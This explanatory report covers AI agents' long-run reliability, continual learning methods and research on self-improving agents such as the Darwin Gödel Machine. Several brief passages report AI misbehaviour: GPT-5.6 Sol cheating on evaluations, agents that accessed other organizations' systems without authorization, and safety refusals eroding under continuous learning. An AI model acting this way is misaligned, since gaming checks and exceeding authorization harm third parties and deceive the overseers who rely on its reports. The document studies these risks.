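In Project Vend, a 2025 trial that Anthropic ran with the company Andon Labs, a Claude model managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. Most benchmark tasks end with a check of the result, but a shop has to keep operating, and each order affects what it can sell later. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models.

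Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, also from 2025, simulates a similar business, so researchers can run it many times. The agent orders products, sets prices and pays a daily fee for its vending machine. Each decision is easy, and the best models of the time made a profit in most runs. But every model also had runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or became stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's input filling up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

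Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what an agent could earn now. But small risks add up over a long run. An agent with a 99% chance of getting through a day without a mistake it can't recover from has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days and less than a 3% chance of getting through a year. An employee who checked the agent's work once a week and fixed any problems would greatly improve those odds, and the agent would still work alone nearly all the time.

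### Working alone and keeping to the task

An agent can run for hours without help and still do things that nobody authorized. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward for speed and finds that it can save five minutes by cutting through private gardens. It completes every delivery without contacting its operator or needing intervention, so it scores very well on most measures of independence. The operator learns about the gardens only when a resident complains.

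GPT-5.6 Sol's results show the same difference. The model cheated without help, and its estimated horizon changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated the cheating. A horizon that counts only honest successes reflects both ability and conduct, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that tries and fails from one that breaks the rules. The second is usually worse to leave unattended, because its work may look finished.

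In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and accessed other organizations' computer systems without authorization. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) links these incidents to growing concern about autonomous agents and to calls within the industry to slow development.

A low rate of intervention can mean that an agent behaved well or that nobody was checking. If one run in 1,000 goes beyond its task, a company that carries out 100,000 runs a month would have 100 such runs. Staff who reviewed a random 1% of all runs would expect to see one of them.

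Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It thinks the important thing is that someone can monitor the agent and step in. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but its data give the argument some support, since experienced users approve actions less often and interrupt more often. However, a person can't interrupt an action that is already complete, such as an email the agent has sent to a customer. If an agent could reliably recognize irreversible actions in advance, it could ask permission only for those, which would be about one in every 125 actions at the rate Anthropic found.

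## Learning from new data after training

When people interrupt a coding agent, they most often correct it or give it missing information. Whether the agent later repeats its mistake depends on what happens to that information. It may be lost when the conversation ends, saved in a file of notes, used in the developer's next training run, or used to update the model's weights immediately.

### Four ways to use new data

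The delivery company in the town with two bridges could respond to a closure in any of these ways:

| Route | At the closed bridge | What persists | Who starts it | Does it count as learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the developer | Engineers add a month of trip records to the training data and send every robot new weights | The new weights, until the next release | The developer | Yes for the company and its robots together, no for a robot alone |
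| Retrieval | The robot looks up the council's list of closures before each trip | The documents, while somebody maintains them | Whoever updates the documents | Researchers disagree |
| Notes or examples in context | The robot writes "near bridge closed" in its log and reads the log before each trip | The notes, while the scaffold keeps them and they fit in the model's input | The robot, its user or its scaffold | Researchers disagree |
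| Weight changes during use | Meeting the barrier triggers a training step | The new weights, until later training overwrites them | The system, by a procedure that engineers wrote | Yes on most definitions |

According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, older research assumed that learning happens in a dedicated training stage, that abilities are in the weights, and that every change comes from gradient-based training on outside data. The survey drops all three assumptions, so a system can also gain abilities through its scaffold, the software around the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) likewise counts any lasting update from an agent's experience as continual learning, whether it changes the weights or a stored state outside them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*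 (2026) reserves the term for changes to the weights. Under this narrower definition, ChatGPT recalling a user's name doesn't count, because it only looks the name up.

In-context learning arguably counts as learning from new data, because users care whether a system does better after experience. A robot that has recorded a barrier in its log can avoid it as reliably as one whose weights have been updated.

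The case against notes is that they don't change the model's underlying abilities. The robot can learn from a note which bridge is closed, but a written description of ice is unlikely to improve its steering as much as thousands of icy trips would. Notes also take up space in the model's input, which *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a transient and limited resource.

Asking what a system can do with new information may be more useful than asking where it stores it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* takes this approach with ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can replace outdated beliefs, combine a new fact with older knowledge, use the fact when a question only hints at it, and recognize what it still doesn't know. For example, a customer on the east bank might ask for a parcel within 15 minutes without mentioning any bridge. If the robot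 replies that the trip now takes 25, it has used the new fact as well as stored it. A robot that uses its log this way has learned in a reasonable sense, provided that the log counts as part of the robot. If the information disappears when the conversation ends, the gain is too brief to count as learning after release.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. The system must get no outside signal about which task it faces or when the task changes. It must operate in one continuous run, with no resets that undo its earlier actions, and must keep updating throughout. A robot that gets new weights once a week fails the requirement to keep updating, and an agent that starts each task on a fresh copy of a computer fails the requirement to avoid resets.

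### Why new training erases old abilities

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training on new data can change weights that old abilities depend on. Suppose a very small model estimates how many minutes a crowd adds to the robot's trip:

delay = w₁ × crowd + w₂ × sunshine

Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The summer data contain only sunny crowds, which add 2 minutes. Both weights start at zero, and training raises w₁ (crowd) and w₂ (sunshine) to 1. The winter data contain only crowds without sunshine, which add 3 minutes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Sunshine is 0 in every winter example, so w₂ stays at 1 while w₁ rises to 3. The model is now right about winter, but it predicts 4 minutes for a sunny crowd instead of 2.

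The model could have fit both summer and winter exactly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training did not find these values because the winter data contain no information about errors in summer. Larger networks have the same problem, which leads to catastrophic forgetting.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, trained LLaMA-3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on events from 2024 and 2025. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy on simple questions about recent events rose from 11% to 71%, but accuracy on facts from before 2024 fell from 46% to 35%.

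### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of pictures drawn from a set of 1,000, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures and then classified 200 new ones.

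The tasks do not get harder and the test covers only the current pair, so a drop in accuracy means the network is learning new tasks less well, regardless of what it has forgotten from earlier ones. With good settings, networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave a larger network five classes of pictures, then ten, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old classes too, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

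The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor, and the robot had to adjust its walk. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. A learning robot's data keep changing even in a stationary environment, because its behaviour changes as it learns.

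Many units in the damaged networks had become dormant, meaning almost never active. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The algorithm periodically resets the lowest-scoring unit with new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, this replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on the paired pictures, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of standard training methods that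 developers can correct in networks of this kind.

The 2024 experiments used small networks, and the researchers wrote that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per turn, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

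Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest declined from the second cycle on, while one with 83 million weights held out until after the seventh. For a model with P weights, the researchers estimate that the decline begins after T turns, where

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula puts the decline at 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, it puts the decline at about 9 trillion tokens, five times as many for a model seven times as large. If developers increased training data in proportion to size, larger models would reach the decline earlier in their training.

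The largest model in the experiment had less than a third of a billion weights, so these forecasts extrapolate far beyond the models tested. The researchers cite some support from earlier work, where models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after training on more than about 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent damage at 2 trillion. The effect in the experiment was also small, and differences between the training languages often hid it. The largest model initially got more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese. The study shows that ordinary language models can lose plasticity, but not that the loss is large enough to matter in current products.

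Models trained on a mix of all eight languages declined too, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Nobody has yet found a full explanation. Dormant units, large weights and poorly focused attention became more common in some of the declining models, but none correlated with the decline in every model.

### Measuring what a system keeps

Researchers test a continual learner by training it on tasks in sequence and testing it on every task after each stage. Suppose the delivery robot learns to handle kerbs, then snow, then road crossings, with these invented success rates:

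| | Kerbs | Snow | Road crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| After training on kerbs | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| After training on snow | 70% | 80% | 35% |
| After training on crossings | 60% | 75% | 85% |

Let R(i, k) be the success rate on task k after stage i, and K the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean of the final row:

Average accuracy = Σ R(K, k) / K = (60 + 75 + 85) / 3 = 73.3%

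Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task between the time the robot learned it and the end:

Backward transfer = Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)] / (K − 1) = [(60 − 90) + (75 − 80)] / 2 = −17.5 points

The sum covers every task except the last. A negative result means forgetting, while a positive one means later training improved earlier skills. A robot that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of 0, which looks perfect, but its average accuracy would be only 21.7%, so the two figures need to appear together.

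Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with tasks the robot has not yet practised. Here, training on kerbs raised success in snow from 20% to 30%, and by the end of the snow stage, success at crossings had risen from 25% to 35%. Forward transfer is therefore 10 points. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* treats this as the more revealing measure because fitting the current task alone cannot raise it.

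These measures all reward a system for retaining everything, which is sometimes a mistake. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the field's usual assumption that a lifelong learner should match a model trained on all its tasks at once. They argue that retaining everything can get in the way of adapting when the environment changes. If one of the robot's old tasks was "cross by the near bridge" and that bridge is now gone, a backward transfer score would still penalize the robot for abandoning the route.

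### Methods that reduce forgetting

The most direct remedy is replay. The system stores some old examples, mixes them into each batch of new ones and trains on both. In the model of crowd delays, a few sunny crowds among the winter examples would lead training to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the solution that fits both seasons. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies storage and privacy as the main drawbacks, since old examples may contain personal data that a company shouldn't keep. Some systems generate imitation examples instead of storing real ones. Even so, *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) reports that in one standard type of image test, many advanced methods need much more computing than simple replay and perform little or no better.

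A second remedy is to penalize changes to important weights. After each task, the system estimates how much its performance depends on each weight. In the next stage, it minimizes the new error plus a penalty. One simple form of the total is

new error + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. This method doesn't need old data. But in the model of crowd delays, a penalty on w₁ as strong as the pull of the winter data would stop w₁ halfway, at 2. The model would then predict 2 minutes for winter crowds and 3 for sunny ones, each wrong by a minute. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't find the weights that fit both seasons, because it protects the old value of w₁ rather than the old prediction. Other methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task, which protects old skills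 better but makes the model larger and reduces how much learning one task improves performance on others.

Self-distillation trains a model on its own output. In the original version of SDFT, a recent method of this kind, the model answers a question with a worked example in its input, and the system records the probability it gives to each possible next word. The model then answers the same question without the example, and training moves its probabilities towards the recorded ones. This changes the model's weights so that it can do without the example what it could previously do only with it. Because the recorded probabilities come from the model itself, they are usually closer to its existing behaviour than text written by someone else.

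Online reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own answers. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right ones get a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that this type of training forgets less because it changes fewer weights and shifts probabilities less. If all eight answers are wrong, however, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so it can learn a new fact this way only if it sometimes guesses it.

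### Different changes favour different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods under one procedure. The researchers turned existing tests into sequences of stages. Between stages, each method could change whatever it normally changes, such as the prompt, a file of notes or the weights. They then tested the system on every stage. The main experiments all used the model Qwen3-8B.

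Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, do not change the model's weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of notes. Ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO train all the weights. SDFT's teacher in this study is the model from the end of the previous stage. SDPO trains the model to prefer the better of its own answers. The last two methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress information. Cartridges adds a small trained block to the model's input. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them, so the changes don't last as long as a written note.

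The first sequence covered three unrelated domains, which were using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology, with 500 training examples each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three domains.

The second sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse on this sequence than it had on new domains, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO had the best result among the methods that change weights.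 On changed facts, it scored an average of 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a peak gain of 6.2 points, and it did not lose accuracy on the stable facts.

This is the paper's best-known contrast, but its own appendix weakens it. Many of the Wikipedia edits only reformatted an entry, so there was no new fact to learn. The researchers removed such edits, rewrote the questions and gave credit for partly correct answers. SDFT then left the stable facts unharmed but didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the final set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Online reinforcement learning can therefore still update facts a little when self-distillation can't, but the severe damage to stable facts seen before these changes probably came largely from faulty data.

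In a third test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise in the following 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62%, while GRPO and the two prompt-based methods got worse. Each year had only 50 test reports, so if the 62% comes from a single remaining year, it means 31 correct answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. With eight methods compared, one such result is weak evidence that SDFT helps the model predict share prices.

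In the last test, the closest to ordinary use, agents carried out chains of linked actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of notes raised a larger model's success on chains of three actions from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success from zero to 40%, but it learned from recordings of a stronger model's successful runs, not from its own experience. On chains of ten actions, even the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

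The study supports the claim that no single method suits every kind of change. It is much weaker evidence for ranking the methods, because its test sets are small and because larger models or models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### Facts that keep changing

Liu and colleagues studied changes that happen over months. For example, the title of world's richest person passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison in 2024 and 2025. A system that only replaces the old name with the new one can report who holds the title now but not who held it in an earlier month.

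They collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 in ten fields, such as company leadership and sports transfers, and tested models whose training data ended in 2023. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA-3.1:

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Facts from several dates | Facts about several subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% | 46% |
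| Training with LoRA | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Plain retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 45% |
| Retrieval in several steps | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 48% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% | 51% |

Three methods that edit individual facts in a model's weights did worse than LoRA on recent events. With one of them, ROME, the model's accuracy on old facts fell to 11%, and it correctly answered only 3% of the simplest recent questions.

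Retrieval did better on recent events but even worse than LoRA on old ones. The document store held nothing from before 2024, so a question about the richest person in 2014 could retrieve only later holders of the title, and the model tended to follow the documents. Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval system, puts the retrieved facts in date order and prompts the model to write down what it recalls about earlier periods. Removing the recall prompt from the GPT-4o version cut its accuracy on old facts from 64% to 6%. The old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but without the prompt the model relied on the new documents instead. This might look like catastrophic forgetting to a user, but an engineer can fix it without any training.

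The results favour retrieval for facts that someone has already written down and dated. They don't show that a system can learn a skill through retrieval. Every retrieval system in the test also had a clean store of correct facts, which a company would have to build and maintain.

### Changing the weights during use

Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS so that an agent can learn a behaviour from its own work. While the agent talks to users, the system stores each conversation with a score from a checking program. At the same time, a background process draws random conversations from this store, uses them to update a small set of added weights and loads the updated weights into the running agent. It uses each conversation for a limited number of updates before discarding it.

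That limit matters because a real conversation happens only once, so the system can't collect several answers to the same situation, as GRPO does. Reusing old conversations lets the system learn more from each one, but an earlier version of the agent produced them. In a test with one of the learning algorithms, performance improved as the system kept conversations longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that.

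The test had 100 scenarios in which the agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated rules while another model, the attacker, tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved, so the environment changed over time. Without learning, the agent followed the rules 27.2% of the time.

| Method | Success on scenarios still to come | Forgetting | Final success on all scenarios |
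|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

PPO and REINFORCE++ are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, while the self-distillation version also uses written feedback. The final column includes scenarios the agent had already trained on, so the first column is a fairer measure of general improvement. In that column, self-distillation more than doubled the success rate, while examples in context hardly helped.

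This is direct evidence that a language model can improve by changing its weights during a stream of interactions. But it comes from the system's own developers and covers one small model on one kind of task. The agent also got reliable feedback from a checking program on whether it had succeeded, which most users don't provide. The result for examples in context may not apply elsewhere either, since the playbook in the Gmail test did help.

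### What deployed products do

The best-known language models get new weights only in separate releases, which their developers can evaluate first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they update the weights. In January 2026, it judged that the most advanced models were not yet learning continually at scale.

Memory features can make a product better at serving one person between releases by saving facts from earlier conversations and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. Retraining on user data can benefit everyone, but only after the next release. If a company retrained its model every night, training on a mistake from Monday could improve the model by Tuesday, and a user might not be able to tell this from learning during use. Unlike with learning during use, the company could still test Tuesday's version before anyone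 relied on it.

The Initiative worries mainly that continuous updates would remove this chance to test. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new training could weaken it. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to explain how to exploit a software flaw, and users often reply, mostly truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually stop refusing, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change the rule. Nobody knows a reliable way to remove a bad lesson from the weights, whereas a company can delete a bad document from a retrieval system.

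The Initiative suggests several safeguards, none fully developed. A regulator could require a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version the regulator tested, or require logs of what the model has learned. Developers could also try to keep safety behaviour in a part of the network that later training can't change, extending the idea of freezing old weights to the abilities that matter most.

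## What self-improvement means and what has been shown

When a company retrains a model on its users' conversations, engineers choose the data, start the training and test the result. The term "self-improvement" implies that the system does at least some of this work. Researchers disagree about how much the system has to do, so the term is used for anything from an agent that edits its own prompt to a machine that designs its own successor.

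### Definitions since 1965

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, which would far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that it may not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something it needs, such as computing power.

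Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that proposes the changes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, that the machine makes a change only if it can prove that the change will raise its expected future reward. The proof must also account for every later change the machine might make. A delivery robot built this way would have to prove that a new route planner was better for all its future deliveries, even though bridges in its town may close. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, where even an extra testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another.

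Ren and colleagues propose a looser definition for agents built around a language model or similar network. They write the agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the set of weights and Σ is the scaffold. In simplified form, self-improvement is an update

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ, E)

E is what the agent produces by working on its tasks, such as results, criticisms of its own work or proposed edits. U is the rule that turns E into new weights or a new scaffold. The change has to outlast the current task, so a plan that the agent discards when the task ends doesn't count. U can be an ordinary training algorithm that people wrote, as long as the agent's own activity supplies the signal.

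*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) sets a higher standard, with three requirements. After pretraining, the system must keep adding knowledge to its weights without catastrophic forgetting. It must generate its own training signal and gain more from it than existing human data can provide. It must also choose its own learning algorithm. Yang's one-sentence version instead requires the system to improve itself better than its creators could. A system might meet all three requirements and still improve itself more slowly than good engineers could improve it.

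*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what changes and who checks the result, without setting a minimum for what counts as self-improvement. A system can improve its behaviour during deployment, its weights during training, the evaluator that judges its work, or the research process that produces new systems. A person may review every change, people may audit an automatic check, or the system may approve its own changes. Nearly all the papers use an automatic check that people audit, and measure improvement against a fixed standard, which the survey calls bounded self-refinement. In open-ended self-improvement, the system can also change the standard.

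### Three test cases

Three ordinary cases count as self-improvement under some of these definitions but not others. In the first, engineers retrain a chatbot on logs of its conversations. In the second, an agent rewrites its own prompts and keeps a new one only if it scores better on test tasks. In the third, a model writes code for the engineers who are building its successor.

| Definition | Chatbot retrained on user logs | Agent that rewrites its prompts | Model that speeds work on its successor |
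|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No, people design the new version | No, the agent only adjusts an existing design | Partly, because people share the design work |
| Gödel machine | No, nobody proves a gain | No, a test score is not a proof | No, nobody proves a gain |
| Ren and colleagues | Borderline | Yes, if the new prompts last | Only if the successor counts as the same agent |
| Yang | No, people choose the data and method | No, the weights stay fixed | No, people still direct the project |
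| Chen and colleagues | Change during training, with people in charge | Change during deployment, with an automatic check | Automated research, with people in charge |

The chatbot is borderline for Ren and colleagues because its own conversations supply the signal, but engineers decide what to do with them. The model that works on its successor does not itself improve, like a single robot in the delivery company's fleet. Only the company developing the models and its series of models, counted as one system, have improved.

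Temporary gains are also hard to classify. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a model estimate its uncertainty about each test question by comparing its two most likely actions. If the two were close in probability, the model wrote one similar practice example, trained briefly on it, answered the real question and was then reset to its original weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.48 percentage points across four tests of agents. The model loses the improvement at each reset, so it doesn't meet any definition of self-improvement that requires a lasting gain.

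### When improvement is recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when it also makes the system better at producing further improvements. An agent that edits its prompts until it writes better poems has not necessarily become better at editing prompts. If an agent's task is coding and it improves by rewriting its own code, it uses the same skill to do the task and to improve itself.

Researchers can test whether self-improvement is recursive by giving an agent's old and new versions the same starting system and the same number of attempts to improve it. Suppose an agent's first rewrite raises its score from 20 to 30, and its second raises it from 30 to 36. If the original version could have raised the score only from 30 to 33, the improvement was recursive. The gains still shrank from 10 points to 6, so recursive improvement doesn't necessarily accelerate.

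By this test, the retrained chatbot is recursive only if it helps the engineers with the next retraining. The model that works on its successor is recursive if the successor is more useful to the engineers than that model was.

### Generate, check, keep and retrain

In one common form of self-training, a model generates answers to a set of problems, a program checks them, and the system trains the model on those that pass, which makes similar answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this to written reasoning by keeping the explanations that ended in the right answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

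A right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with four options each, can work out 200 and guesses the rest. It will get about 200 of the other 800 right by luck. The system then keeps and trains on about 400 explanations, roughly half of them unsound. A later method, ReST-MCTS*, reduces this problem by scoring the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

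In STaR, people supplied the problems and the answers. Newer self-play systems such as Absolute Zero have the model write the problems too. According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of self-play works remarkably well when a program can check the solutions.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 10, the loop can make the correct answer its usual one. Like GRPO, though, the loop gains nothing from problems the model never solves. Acikgoz and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as drawing out knowledge already hidden in the weights. Even if training only improves reliability, a user who asks once would notice the difference between a 10% and a 60% chance of a right answer.

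### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proof with a test. They began with one simple coding agent, built around a frozen language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
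2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, and the best version solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The later versions could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

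A control run provides some evidence of recursion. In that run, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon tapered off, so the improved versions were probably better at making improvements as well as at the test tasks. The archive also mattered, because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent. A system that kept only the current leader would have abandoned that line.

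Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the gain, because some versions score well on the test tasks by luck. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used for selection, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. But the improvements carried over to new conditions. The agent that did best on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never seen those tasks. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the redesigned agent solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original design.

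SWE-bench Verified has since become much less trusted. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit focused on problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is probably lower. These faults make the 50% score a poor measure of absolute ability, but they affect the comparison between the first and last versions less, because both used the same frozen model. Better tools might still have helped that model apply memorized solutions. The Polyglot results are more reliable evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues note, that benchmark is less likely to be in the training data.

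The agent changed only its scaffold. The system could not alter the rules for choosing parent agents and scoring their offspring, which people had written. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure for turning test results into instructions about what to change. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor, that procedure is part of the code the agent can rewrite. This allowed the researchers to test recursion directly. They took agents that had developed on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and had them improve a system for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

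With 50 attempts each, the original agent produced a median gain of zero and the experienced ones a gain of 63 percentage points. The researchers also separated the part of the agent that makes changes from the part that does the task. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part that does the task. So what the agents had learned about making improvements was useful in a new subject. For instance, they had created a record of which changes had worked. The 63 points overstate how much better they became at grading, because the starting systems scored zero and the original one failed only because its answers were in the wrong format.

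The evidence that these gains build on one another is weak. When the agents could keep rewriting their own improvement procedure for 200 attempts, those with earlier experience reached 64.0% and those without it 61.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. In another run, the system started from a grading program that already worked, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

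### AlphaEvolve's savings

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar search to improve other programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and good versions become the starting points for more changes. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

According to Google DeepMind's own figures, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23% speedup in one of the core routines used to train the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

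These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they are a weak form of feedback. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% means the routine took up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved at most that 5%. To keep speeding up AI development, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding such savings in other parts of the process.

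### The need for a reliable check

All these searches need a way to tell helpful changes from useless or harmful ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes help, and a check accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 20% of the rest. The system then keeps 9 helpful changes and 18 others, so two-thirds of what it keeps is useless or harmful. If the check accepts only 2% of the rest, the system keeps about 2 of them along with the 9 helpful changes.

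Chen and colleagues rank the available checks by reliability:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Needs a problem in formal language |
| Execution | Software tests or a benchmark | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | A second model that scores the answers | Training can exploit the judge's mistakes |
| The model's own confidence | Agreement among its answers | Rewards confident mistakes |

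Across the papers in their survey, stronger checks went with stronger improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

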